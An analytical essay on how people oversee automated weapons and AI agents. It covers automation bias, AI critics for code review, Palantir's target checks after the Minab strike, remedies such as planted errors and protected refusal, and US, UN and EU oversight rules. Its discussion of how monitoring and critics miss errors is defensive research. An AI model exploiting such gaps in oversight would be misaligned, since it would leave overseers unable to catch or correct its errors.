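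Agents also still make enough mistakes to give their users practice at catching them. Their reliability varies widely between tasks, which may help too, since people in Parasuraman and colleagues' flight simulation caught more faults when the software's reliability varied. This advantage will shrink as agents improve.

A programmer who runs a faulty program may find out within minutes that it fails. Patriot crews had much less to learn from, because the Army classified its inquiry reports on the 2003 incidents. But programmers get fast feedback only on errors that tests can reveal, and tests would not reveal labels shifted by one frame, as in the fruit-fly example.

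### Breadth, numbers and training

The Army could have warned Patriot crews about a known fault in the software, but that remedy would work poorly for AI agents. Mitchell and colleagues observe that developers build agents to be flexible, so nobody can list in advance everything they might do or every way they might fail. Most organisations cannot afford to test agents' behaviour thoroughly over many steps.

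Anything users learn about an agent's weaknesses may soon be out of date. Wood and Rebera warn that developers may retrain a system within months or weeks, before anyone has fully reviewed the previous version. Norman thought a novice needs two years to gain basic expertise. In that time, someone learning to supervise an agent may have to deal with several models.

Supervising many agents may also be harder than supervising the missiles in the Tomahawk simulation. Agents that work together can fail in how they interact, for instance when one doesn't pass on information that another needs, and an overseer who checks each agent separately could miss such failures. If every agent can communicate with every other, going from 8 agents to 16 raises the number of possible pairs from 28 to 120.

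Military operators have the advantage in training. Patriot crews were certified, although experts dismissed the certification as a learner's permit, while many people who oversee AI agents have no certification at all. Mitchell and colleagues add that people who oversee agents are usually also their users. They want the finished work, so they have a reason to approve it that a soldier at a console doesn't share. But agent users may find it easier to refuse, if they can see that they should, because a programmer who rejects an agent's work risks a delay, while an operator who wrongly holds fire risks his comrades' lives.

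### Overseeing a system better than any expert

The Army could in principle teach Patriot crews much of the skill they lacked, because experienced warrant officers had it and an examiner could tell whether a trainee had identified a track correctly. If an AI system is better than any expert, nobody can teach its overseer the skill or mark the answers. The overseer hasn't lost this skill, because nobody ever had it, so a longer course wouldn't supply it.

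People can sometimes check work that they could not do. Few can factor 8,051 in their heads, but anyone with a pencil can confirm that 83 × 97 is correct. Patriot crews could never calculate by hand how to intercept a ballistic missile, but their job was to judge whether the track was really a missile, and a person who knows how aircraft fly can sometimes do that. Wood and Rebera describe a similar case, in which opaque security software flags an unarmed man as a threat. The user doesn't know why, but she looks at the video and sees that he isn't carrying a weapon.

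In each of these cases, the overseer can test the result independently. There is no such test for much of what people might want from a very capable agent. A research strategy or the design of a large program can look sound to every qualified reviewer, and its faults may take years to appear.

An overseer who is less accurate than the system can still help by disagreeing, as long as her disagreement leads to an investigation rather than an automatic override. For example, an AI system might answer 10,000 yes-or-no questions and get 99% right, while an expert answers them separately and gets 90% right, with mistakes unrelated to the system's. They would disagree 1,080 times, and the system would be right in 990 of those cases. If the expert overruled it each time, accuracy would fall from 99% to 90%. But the disputed cases would include 90 of the system's 100 errors, so investigators could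 find most of its mistakes by closely checking about a tenth of the answers.

Checking a system's answers against an expert's works less well if both find the same questions hard, because they will make some of the same mistakes. It also requires someone who can settle their disagreements. If nobody can, the expert's disagreement is a reason for caution, but the system is still more likely to be right.

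Gaube and colleagues call the most demanding goal of oversight "synergy", meaning that a person and a system together do better than either would alone. With a very capable system, this requires the person to contribute something the system lacks. Wood and Rebera think people can, because software may correctly identify an enemy soldier and still miss the reasons not to attack him. They also argue that this judgement can't be written down as rules, because if it could, engineers could build it into the machine.

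The argument about rules is weak, because machine-learning systems acquire many abilities that nobody has written down as rules. The example of the soldier is better. However accurately software identifies him, someone has to decide whether killing him is worth the consequences, and people may want to keep making that decision even if they are not especially good at it.

### How an AI critic can help

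Scalable oversight refers to methods, often AI-assisted, for supervising systems that outperform their supervisors. Many of these methods are meant to replace a question the overseer can't answer with one she can.

Suppose an agent writes 400 lines of code for an online shop, and a reviewer reads them and finds nothing wrong. A second AI model, the critic, then reads the code and reports that an order for minus two items passes every check, so the shop pays the customer. The reviewer might never have thought of this, but she can test it by entering such an order. If the shop pays out, she knows the fault is real without having to trust the critic or understand how it found the fault.

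The AI critic has to give the overseer something she can test. If it reports only that the code is unsafe, she has a second machine's verdict and no better way to judge it. A report of no faults doesn't show that the code is sound either. The critic may have missed some, perhaps because its developers trained it on much the same material as the agent.

How much a critic helps depends on whether the reviewer keeps reading the code. Suppose she finds 40% of faults by herself and the critic finds 70%, their misses are independent, and she can confirm every real fault it reports. If she reads the code and also tests the critic's reports, she catches 82% of faults (1 − 0.6 × 0.3). If she only tests the reports, she catches 70%, still well above the 40% she finds alone.

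Then the agent starts making a new kind of error, and the critic finds only 10% of these. If the reviewer still reads the code and still catches 40% on her own, she and the critic together catch 46% (1 − 0.6 × 0.9). If she relies on the critic, she catches 10%, far fewer than the 40% she would have caught without it. She should also read the code before she sees the critic's report. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on anchoring, in which people agree with an AI system's decision more often if they see it before forming their own.

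### Does assistance improve judgement or only agreement?

When an AI system is usually right, people can become more accurate just by agreeing with it more. To find out whether their judgment has also improved, researchers have to look separately at the cases where the system is wrong.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) did this for 122 low-confidence questions, where human judgement is most needed. One kind of help, "Top-2", apparently showed people the AI's two leading answers. It raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on questions the AI had got right and by 5.3 points on questions the AI had got wrong, though the smaller gain could easily be chance.

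People adopted the AI's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% when it was wrong, so they were only slightly able to tell the difference. If the AI were right on half of such questions, a suggestion that a person adopted would have only a 56% chance of being right. The assistance was useful overall and did no measurable harm where the AI was wrong, but it gave people little help in dealing with the AI's errors, which is mainly what an overseer is there to do.

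Dividing questions into subtasks, a common idea in scalable oversight, does not always make them easier to answer well. The same study tried a method that seems to have done this. On questions the AI had got right, people who used it scored 25.1 points lower than those with Top-2 help, which implies that they did no better than people with no help.

Whether AI help improves people's judgment depends on the kind of help. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) compared several kinds by having people judge factual accuracy in 280 examples. Those who received search results and selected evidence were right 73.3% of the time, significantly more often than people without help (p = 0.023). The AI's reasoning, verdicts and confidence ratings brought no significant improvement. The paper suggests that a verdict may help people when the AI is right and mislead them when it is wrong.

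People who received the search results and evidence also did better than those in a condition called "Debate" (p = 0.003). In a debate, AI systems typically argue for opposing answers while a person judges. The evidence for this difference is stronger than the evidence for the improvement over no help (p = 0.023), which is not very strong when researchers compare several kinds of assistance.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports a more encouraging result from legal work. Reviewers checked whether cases met the requirements for a default judgment, a ruling against someone who has not responded to a lawsuit. An assistant that supplied citations raised their accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and cut their time per requirement by over 25%. Their accuracy in judging whether there was an agreement to the debt rose from 95% to 98%, which removed 60% of the errors.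 Their confidence rose only modestly, in line with their accuracy, so the assistant seems to have done more than reassure them.

These results suggest that people benefit more from evidence they can check than from a verdict they have to trust. The task is difficult even with good evidence. *Confirmation bias* (2025), which reports two studies of human judges, stresses that it is hard to help people who can see an AI's output and know that the AI is usually right.

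Researchers have to know the correct answers to score people's responses in such studies. The results therefore apply to overseers who know less than the best experts, and are only indirect evidence about systems that are better than any expert. Accuracy with an assistant also doesn't show how well reviewers would do without it after a year of using it.

### Palantir's checks after Minab

After Minab, Palantir added tools to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target, giving the US military something like a critic for its targets. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* quotes Bloomberg's source as saying that the tools flag inconsistencies human reviewers may have missed. Zee News cites the same source as saying that they had already found some anomalies. There are no public figures for how many of these were real errors or how many errors the tools missed.

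Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, disputes Bloomberg's account of the strike and thinks human error was the likely cause. But he confirms the company responded by building more AI. In Asianet Newsable's *PLTR Stock At Record High*, he says the new AI "double checks more of the work outside the process that we own".

An earlier Palantir tool, the Collateral Concern Check, shows how much such a check depends on its data. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, the tool searches the area around a proposed target for schools, hospitals and housing. It always consults the No Strike List, a worldwide list of civilian sites, but that list can be out of date. Users choose the other data, the size of the area and how many times to run the check. Such a check would have helped with the Minab school only if one of the chosen sources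 included the school.

The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* suggests automatically checking targets against public services such as Google Maps and referring any anomalies to a person. This could work well because it would add evidence from outside the military database that all the Minab reviewers relied on. The school had a website, and a machine is well suited to looking for one because the search takes patience more than expertise.

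The same tools could make people more dependent on Maven. Staff now have more reason to expect Maven to flag old intelligence, which gives a busy officer a better excuse not to check for it himself.

Sankar also says that tasks which took 50 people two weeks now take one person four hours. With 40-hour weeks, that is a fall from 4,000 hours of work to 4. Much of the saved work was probably tedious, but it also gave those 50 people many chances to notice something odd. The Decoder reports that target vetting, which checks the accuracy of the intelligence, is optional under US doctrine. One former senior intelligence official considers it unthinkable for a commander to skip it, but commanders may become more willing to do so once they believe that software has already done the job.

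Palantir's tools are still worth having, and if they find errors like the one at Minab, removing them to keep staff alert would be a mistake. With these tools, the military is in the same position as the code reviewer with a critic. It will catch more of the errors the software can detect, but may catch fewer of the others if its staff stop looking for them.

### Does oversight matter less as reliability rises?

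There is a good case that human oversight matters less when a machine rarely errs. The formula for uncaught errors implies that if a machine errs once in 1,000 decisions, its overseer can prevent very little harm in ordinary conditions, and her false alarms may do more damage than the errors she stops. Albergotti makes a military version of this argument about Minab, blaming people for an error that AI would probably not have made.

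For many tasks, measuring a system's reliability means asking people to judge its results. If a system is wrong 10% of the time and its overseers notice a tenth of its errors, they will record a reliability of 99%. If they then become less competent and notice only one error in 100, they will record 99.9%, although the system is no better. An organisation that reduced oversight as recorded reliability rose would then be reducing it when its overseers had become worse at noticing errors.

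Defenders of the position can reply that some outcomes don't depend on anybody's judgement, such as whether an interceptor hits a missile or whether a program crashes. Where such outcomes are known quickly and cover what matters, people can safely stop approving routine steps. But people can't tell from an explosion whether the man it killed was a fighter, and a program can run without errors while doing the wrong analysis. For such work, a rising reliability figure is a reason to examine how people arrived at it.

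### Should people supervise goals and limits instead of actions?

Commanders give soldiers an aim and rules of engagement, and rarely approve each shot. The user of an agent could likewise state the purpose, block access to payments or private files, and review the results. This approach suits agents that take far more steps than anyone can read. Reviewing results can also reveal things an overseer would miss when approving actions one at a time. Gaube and colleagues give the example of fairness between groups, which an overseer may be able to judge only from many decisions.

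But people who supervise goals can choose the wrong ones. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the US and Israel had struck 13,000 targets in Iran by the end of the first month, yet almost nine months into the war Iran was still attacking American forces in the region. Former officials say the AI-supported systems largely performed as programmed. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". If he is right, leaders failed at supervising goals, the task this position would leave to them.

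Limits can also fail because people may choose not to apply them. David Deptula, a retired American general, welcomes tools that check for civilians near a target, but told Air & Space Forces Magazine that he would not use them in a war with China. He expects thousands or tens of thousands of targets a day in such a war, and thinks the important ones would be far from civilians. A US defence department official warned in the same article that greater speed brings a much higher risk to civilians.

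The best reply is that individual approvals would not have corrected the strategy in Iran either. An officer who spends all day approving targets has little time to ask whether the campaign is working. Limits also have the advantage that software can enforce them, blocking a payment even if nobody is watching. But to set sensible limits, people have to know how the work tends to go wrong, and they learn much of this from individual cases. Some of them therefore need to keep examining individual actions, although a sample is often enough if the errors are reversible.

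### Must overseers be able to do the work?

Bainbridge's argument about plant operators and the error in the fruit-fly laboratory both support a strict rule that people should oversee only work they could do themselves. But no Patriot crew would meet it, because people have never been able to intercept a ballistic missile by hand. The rule would also forbid the use of an AI system that was better than every expert, even if people could easily check its results.

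A more defensible version requires overseers to have the skills to check the work, which people usually acquire by doing at least some of it. Shen and Tamkin's trial supports this, since developers who learned a library with AI knew less about it afterwards than those who learned it without AI. These skills may also be specific to a field. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that experts rely too much on AI just outside their own field, as when an experienced developer has an agent write in an unfamiliar programming language. Knowledge of the subject may therefore matter more than general skill at supervising agents.

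The strict rule is right for work that has to continue when the system fails. Most companies can wait for a failed coding agent to work again, but if software that looks for bleeding in brain scans fails in an emergency department, a doctor has to read the scans. Even in that kind of work, not every overseer needs the full skill. Gaube and colleagues describe arrangements where an operator monitors individual outputs and an expert reviews the borderline cases. The hospital needs enough doctors on duty who can still read a scan unaided, but the engineer who watches for changes in the software's error rate doesn't have to be one of them.

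## What would keep overseers competent, and what do the rules require?

People who oversee a reliable machine get little practice at doing its task themselves. A hospital that needs doctors who can read a brain scan unaided, for example, has to arrange practice for them. Most remedies supply such practice artificially, while others give overseers more time, test them, or protect them when they refuse. Hardly anyone has tried these remedies on people who supervise weapons or AI agents, so most of the evidence comes from airports, cockpits and laboratory tasks.

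### Planting errors among real decisions

Airport X-ray screeners almost never see a bomb. To keep them looking for one, many airports use threat image projection, software that adds a picture of a weapon to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. If the screener flags the bag, she sees a message that it was a test, and if she lets it pass, the message shows what she missed.

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools in cluttered pictures. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in 100 did. A follow-up by Wolfe and colleagues, *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007), found that this happened because people wanted stronger evidence before reporting a target, although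 they could still tell targets from clutter as well as before. Several attempts to correct this failed, but short bursts of practice with frequent targets and full feedback worked, and the correction lasted for a while after targets became rare again.

This is good evidence for using planted errors in visual search, but weaker evidence for using them in reviewing targets or code, where finding an error can take an hour and a lot of knowledge.

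Suppose an overseer reviews 200 decisions a day and the machine makes one error per 1,000. She would see a real error about once every five working days. If her employer plants four errors a day, she gets 20 more chances to practise over those five days, and her reviews increase by about 2%.

The model of suspicion scores that explained why deference can be rational gives a rough idea of the benefit. The planted errors raise the share of wrong decisions on her screen from 0.1% to about 2%. If she can't tell planted errors from real ones, she has reason to object at a lower level of suspicion. Over a year of 250 working days, with 50 real errors, the model gives these results:

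| | Real errors caught | Correct decisions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| No planted errors | 11 | 4 |
| Planted errors that look like real ones | 29 | 133 |
| Planted errors that she recognises at once | 11 | 4 |

In the model, planting realistic errors raises the share of errors the overseer catches from 21% to 58%, but she also stops about seven more correct decisions for each extra error she catches. Those extra stops are worth it when a strike on a building can wait a day, but not in work where errors are easy to fix. The model includes only the change in her willingness to object, so the benefit would be larger if practice also made her better at telling good decisions from bad ones.

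### Why unrealistic tests fail

In the last row of the table, the planted errors don't resemble real ones, so the overseer can recognise the tests. She knows that everything else on her screen is still right 999 times in 1,000. She has no reason to become more suspicious of it, so she catches no more real errors than before.

Her employer may draw the opposite conclusion. Suppose the planted errors are all wrong totals, while the real errors come from records that nobody has updated, like the entry for the school in Minab. She learns to check totals, and in four weeks she catches 76 of the 80 planted errors and one of the four real ones. Her employer perhaps doesn't know about the three she missed, so he records a detection rate of 95%, based on the planted errors. He might reasonably decide that she can handle more work.

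Past errors with the details changed are probably the best source of realistic tests. A military could build a test from the Minab file, with an old database entry, recent images of a playground and a school website. But such tests would cover only the kinds of error that somebody eventually noticed. To find others, an organisation would have to thoroughly investigate a random sample of approved decisions, which is expensive.

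Planted errors also have to be harmless. Nobody should feed a live battery false tracks like the one behind the F/A-18 shootdown, so air-defence crews need simulators. Planting errors is safer in a queue of proposed targets or code changes, as long as software withdraws each planted item before anyone can act on it.

Even then, the overseer may stop taking errors seriously. With 20 planted errors for each real one, about 95% of the errors she finds will be tests if she is equally good at finding both kinds. This is a greater worry for moral engagement than for skill, because someone who nearly always learns that nobody was in danger might start to treat the work as a game. She should have to respond in full to each error before she learns whether it was a test.

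### Rehearsing failures

Simulated failures let overseers experience a machine going wrong before they face a real failure. *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008) tested the effect of such training, using a simulated process plant with software that diagnosed faults. Some of the 24 participants saw the software fail during training, while others were only told that it could. Those who had seen it fail checked its later advice more thoroughly, but they still did not check everything they should have.

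Experiencing failure therefore seems to have more effect than a warning, although the sample was small and the participants were new to the task. The experiment does not show how long the effect would last in someone who then watched a nearly perfect machine for two years.

Rehearsals also need surprises, as Hawley argued for Patriot crews. Casner, Geven and Williams tested 18 airline pilots in *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013). The pilots handled emergencies well when they were presented as in training, but when the same emergencies came unexpectedly, their responses were less appropriate and varied much more from pilot to pilot. An organisation that runs the same drill every year may therefore be measuring how well people remember the drill rather than how well they would handle an unexpected emergency.

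This makes good rehearsals take a lot of work, because somebody has to keep inventing scenarios and overseers have to leave their normal work to go through them. Air defence may have no alternative, since real failures are rare and seconds matter. AI agents change so often that last year's scenarios may no longer resemble anything the current agent does.

Simulations could also train moral engagement if they included scenarios in which the software makes no error, such as one where the machine correctly identifies an enemy soldier who is trying to surrender. Even if Vallor's doubts about simulators are justified, an instructor can at least ask why the trainee approved the strike.

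### Doing some of the work by hand

People can also keep a skill by using it on real work. In *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996), people watched for software failures in a flight simulation while doing other tasks. Some did the monitored task by hand for ten minutes in the middle of the session, and after handing it back to the software they detected more of its failures than people who had never taken over. Ten minutes is too short to rebuild a lost skill, so the manual work probably helped their attention more than their ability.

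Which skills overseers practise matters as much as how often they practise. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and took away various kinds of automation. The pilots' skill at handling the controls was mostly intact, even if they seldom flew by hand. They had more trouble with thinking tasks, such as keeping track of where they were without a map display and recognising that an instrument had failed. Bainbridge worried about both kinds of skill, but this study suggests that the thinking skills need more practice. A programmer who wants to remain able to supervise an agent should probably spend her manual hours diagnosing faults rather than typing code.

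The obvious drawback of giving cases to people instead of the machine is worse decisions. If people get 5% of cases wrong and the machine gets 0.1% wrong, giving people 1,000 cases adds about 49 errors. An organisation can avoid most of these by having the machine do the same cases in parallel and investigating every disagreement, but this takes extra time.

Of the remedies, manual work also answers Vallor most directly. An officer who regularly builds a target file from the original sources has to ask who lives in the building. The officer can prepare a decision in full without being the one whose decision is acted on, so an army doesn't need to send people to kill by hand for practice, and it shouldn't.

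### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

Overseers get some of the same practice if they record their own judgement before seeing the software's proposal, which also protects them from anchoring on its answer. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos compared several ways of presenting AI advice to 199 people. One required participants to decide first and another made them wait for the advice. Taken together, these designs reduced people's reliance on wrong advice more than explanations of the AI's reasoning did. Participants least liked the designs that worked best, so an organisation that lets staff choose their own interface may lose the benefit.

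In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI assistant. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's advice agreed with it less often, whether or not it was right. They were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion when they disagreed with the AI. Committing to an answer early may make people less willing to reconsider it, as well as more independent of the AI.

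Answering first doesn't guarantee that people will stand by their answer. Participants in Holbrook and colleagues' drone experiment answered before the robot did, and still reversed most of their answers when it disagreed, though they had little evidence to go on. Having overseers answer first probably works best where they can investigate the case properly and where disagreements go to a third person, so that the overseer doesn't have to give in or insist.

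Judging every case unaided first would cancel much of the time that automation saves, but doing so for a sample is practical. Suppose a normal review takes two minutes and an unaided judgement takes ten. If the overseer judges 10 of her 200 daily cases unaided first, this adds 80 minutes to a working day of six hours and forty minutes. The software should choose the ten at random so that she can't reserve the method for easy cases.

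Making a judgment before seeing the AI's advice might help overseers stay morally engaged, because they have to reach their own decision before they can share responsibility with a machine. Researchers could test this by repeating the cadets' drone task and having half the cadets commit to a decision before they see the advice.

### Limiting workload and certifying people

Under European aviation rules, a screener may normally look at X-ray images for no more than 20 minutes at a time, and must then spend at least ten minutes away from them. This limit fits the research on vigilance. Keeping a screen continuously staffed under the rule takes one and a half people, although screeners can do other jobs during their time away from the images.

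Time limits do less for people who review proposals. A programmer can take plenty of breaks and still approve changes she hasn't read. Her employer would do better to limit the number or size of the changes she approves in a day. Once she reaches that limit, the employer has to hire more reviewers, let work wait, or openly decide that some of it needs no review. The company He and colleagues studied had no such limit, and the number of unreviewed changes grew.

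Choosing the limit is difficult. The Tomahawk simulation suggests a rough limit for missiles, but nobody has a comparable figure for agents, whose work varies too much for a single number. A limit also doesn't keep overseers competent by itself, because an overseer who has time to ask who is in the building may use it for something else.

An employer can test how well an overseer uses her power to stop decisions. Certification would then depend on the share of errors she catches and the share of correct decisions she wrongly stops, instead of on the courses she has finished. A score based on both is harder to game than one based only on errors caught, because someone who objects to everything catches every error but also stops every correct decision.

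Such a score needs many test cases. If an overseer catches 16 of 20 planted errors, her true detection rate could plausibly be from 58% to 92%. If she catches 64 of 80, the range narrows to between 70% and 87%. Four planted errors per working day would supply 80 in four weeks. If real errors occurred once every five working days, she would need more than a year and a half to encounter 80, and her employer would not learn about most of those she missed.

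As with planted errors, a high score on a detection test means little if the cases are unrealistic. The tests also cost money when people fail, and an armed force short of operators will be tempted to lower the pass mark. A test score also can't show whether someone who sees an error will act on it when her commander wants the strike to go ahead.

### Protecting people who refuse

Protected authority to refuse means that an overseer can stop an action on reasonable doubt without being penalized, even if the machine turns out to have been right. Without this protection, an operator who fears blame has an incentive to agree with the machine.

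The direct evidence is thin, because nobody has compared overseers with and without such protection. Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments offer an indirect argument. In the best-known version, 26 of 40 people followed orders to give what they were told were the strongest electric shocks. When two actors posing as participants refused to continue, only 4 of 40 people gave the strongest shocks. Later researchers have questioned whether everyone believed the shocks were real, but the difference between the two versions is large. It suggests that a formal right to refuse will do little in a unit where nobody has seen anyone use it.

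American aviation offers a practical model. Pilots who promptly report their own unintentional mistakes to a NASA programme can avoid some penalties, and they submit a great many reports. This shows that protection makes people more willing to disclose errors, although stopping a commander's strike takes more courage than filing a report the next day.

Protecting operators who refuse an engagement carries a risk in air defence, because a mistaken refusal can let a missile through. A service could accept more of that risk for tracks that might be aircraft than for fast ballistic tracks. It should also examine approvals as closely as refusals, because an inquiry becomes a punishment for refusing if only refusals lead to one.

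Of these measures, protected refusal bears most directly on moral engagement, because moral engagement includes being willing to refuse. It doesn't help an operator who can't read the display well enough to notice when there is something to refuse. Judging first and regular manual work could support both skill and moral engagement, while planted errors and certification mainly support skill.

### What American rules ask of operators

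The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and revised it in 2023. Its central requirement is that autonomous weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Directive does not define "appropriate". In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, the US government explained that the phrase does not require manual control of the weapon, and that judgement about how, when, where and why to use it can be enough.

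The Directive requires the armed services to train operators and commanders to understand what a system's autonomy can and can't do under realistic conditions, and to review that training periodically. The interface must be understandable to trained operators, show them the system's status and give them clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Training and displays of this kind might have prevented the Patriot shootdowns of 2003.

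But a service can meet the training duty without measuring whether anyone detects errors. The Directive sets no maximum workload and gives no special protection to an operator who holds fire. New autonomous weapons normally need extra review by senior officials, but the Directive exempts human-supervised systems that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden attacks by missiles and other objects. There is good reason for the exemption, since these weapons are familiar and save lives, but they resemble the systems with the best-documented failures of supervision.

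The Pentagon approved a revised targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it, according to a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV. The doctrine contrasts current practice, in which a person initiates actions, with future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". People would then do more monitoring and less deciding, moving from in the loop to on the loop. The document also raises the possibility that the speed of war will require completely autonomous systems.

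This vision appears in a chapter on the future. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The doctrine warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight, and it calls for clear ethical guidelines but doesn't supply them. If commanders follow the vision before the services work out how to train people for it, they could repeat the Army's mistake with Patriot.

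A presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September, to update its policy on autonomy in weapons. No revised Directive seems to have become public by late November. The Pentagon may have met the deadline without publishing the update, since the public learned of the April doctrine only because Bloomberg obtained it.

### What the UN experts agreed, and what they removed

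The group of governmental experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) spent three years drafting elements for a possible instrument. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting, records that the group adopted them by consensus on 4 September 2026. The delegates had stopped the clock that day and talked into the next morning. The text is not binding. According to The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, a Reuters report, the United States sought flexibility on how people exercise judgement.

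A few days earlier, the draft had asked for quite a lot. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) lists what it counted as human judgement and control:

- a responsible chain of command that can assess whether an attack is lawful and ethical
- limits on the weapon's targets, area, duration and number of engagements
- assurance that only a person can change its targets or mission
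- a way to deactivate it

A December 2025 version of the draft, CCW GGE LAWS (2025), would also have had states ensure that people understood a weapon's capabilities and limitations, partly by training operators and their superiors. Acheson (2026) reports in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that some participants already thought this too weak, because the draft treated training and testing as recommendations. Others wanted new training whenever an AI system was modified, which would also be a sensible rule for AI agents.

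In September the chair changed the wording on understanding. According to a United Nations transcript, he explained that understanding is difficult to ensure, so the text would instead ensure that the system "can be understood". His later summary of the agreed elements uses the same idea and does not mention training. The change matters for overseers because an engineer may be able to understand a weapon that the lieutenant operating it does not. The chair was right that no government can guarantee an operator's understanding, but a government can test it.

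States also argued about the order of three words. Earlier drafts required "human judgement and control", while the final text refers to "control and human judgment". In another transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Israel's delegate said the old phrase could suggest continuous control over a weapon in operation, and that people can exercise judgement through the weapon's design, its settings and the decision to activate it. Human Rights Watch had urged states to attach "human" to both nouns. Turkey then put on record, in a further United Nations transcript, that the new phrase should not be read as requiring constant direct human control.

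Singapore's delegate made the best argument against requiring such control. He was discussing a proposal that people should be able to act on their judgement throughout a weapon's operation. In air defence, he said, threats arrive within seconds, so a person is unlikely to have the cognitive ability to intervene meaningfully. The Patriot record supports him. A treaty that required a veto in those conditions would require crews to do something they often can't.

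The ICRC's delegate offered a way around the problem, arguing that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects, but not necessarily the weapon directly. On that view, the important decisions come before launch, when someone decides where the weapon may operate, for how long and against what. People have time to think about those decisions, but they also need practice making them, since a commander has to foresee how the weapon will behave in a place she may know only from maps.

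Some limits on autonomous weapons would leave an overseer less to foresee. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asked states to ban autonomous weapons that target people, and to allow only targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. These stay military, unlike a bus that may carry troops in the morning and civilians by the afternoon. The ban on targeting people would also mean that a surrendering soldier no longer depends on someone noticing him. The draft contained neither limit, although an earlier version had included the second.

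According to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), Russia and the United States insisted on changes that further weakened the text in the final negotiations. It still affirms the need for human control and judgement, but it no longer refers to ethical considerations or to the predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability of weapons. An overseer needs to know how often a weapon errs, and in what conditions, to judge when to doubt it. If no rule requires a government to find this out, she may have to rely on what her commanders believe, as Patriot's crews did.

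The decision of 21 November 2026 leaves all of this open for two more years. States agreed to "develop" an instrument because some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any of them can block a stronger text. Russia has said that each state should decide its own forms of human control, which would make a common standard for overseers unlikely.

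### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires more of overseers than the American or UN texts do, but it excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. Article 14 covers high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Developers must build these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority".

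The Act's mention of authority is valuable because even skilled people can't oversee anything if they aren't allowed to refuse. It contains no guidance on how to protect someone who uses that authority and turns out to be wrong.

Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias. Awareness alone is probably a weak remedy, since in Bahner and colleagues' experiment a warning helped less than practice with failures. A company could satisfy much of the article with a warning on the screen, unless regulators interpret "effectively" to require evidence that overseers catch errors.

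For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric traits, at least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. Even when they check separately, two people who look at the same poor photograph may make the same mistake, as the reviewers of the Minab target did.

These duties do not yet apply to most high-risk systems. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU postponed them shortly before then. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. The delay gives regulators time to decide what counts as proof of effective oversight, but companies are choosing how to supervise their agents before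 the law applies. Most general coding agents fall outside the high-risk category anyway.

Neither the Directive nor the AI Act requires anyone to measure how many errors an overseer catches. Public accounts of the targeting doctrine and the UN elements mention no such requirement either.

### Do oversight rules make bad systems acceptable?

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, thinks rules of this kind can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that call for human oversight. The policies depend on people being able to notice and correct an algorithm's errors. Green reviewed the research and concluded that people mostly can't do this reliably. Some defer too much to the algorithm, and others override its good advice.

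If Green is right, an oversight rule fails and also helps governments justify using doubtful algorithms, because they can answer critics by pointing to the person who makes the final decision. The public feels safer than it is, and the agency and the vendor can blame that person when something goes wrong. Elish's "moral crumple zone" describes that person's position after an accident, and Green argues that the rule also helped to get the system approved.

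His objection applies to weapons too. People accept a targeting system more easily when they are assured that a human is always in the loop, and that assurance remains literally true even when the human has 20 seconds per target. Hawley made much the same complaint about "a warm body" at the Patriot console.

One reply is that people are worse at oversight in some conditions than in others. Cadets resisted wrong advice better than civilians did, and people judged better when they had evidence they could check. In much of the research that discouraged Green, people had little training, little time or no way to verify the advice. Requiring better conditions might therefore improve oversight, while scrapping the requirement for human oversight would remove the person who occasionally catches an error.

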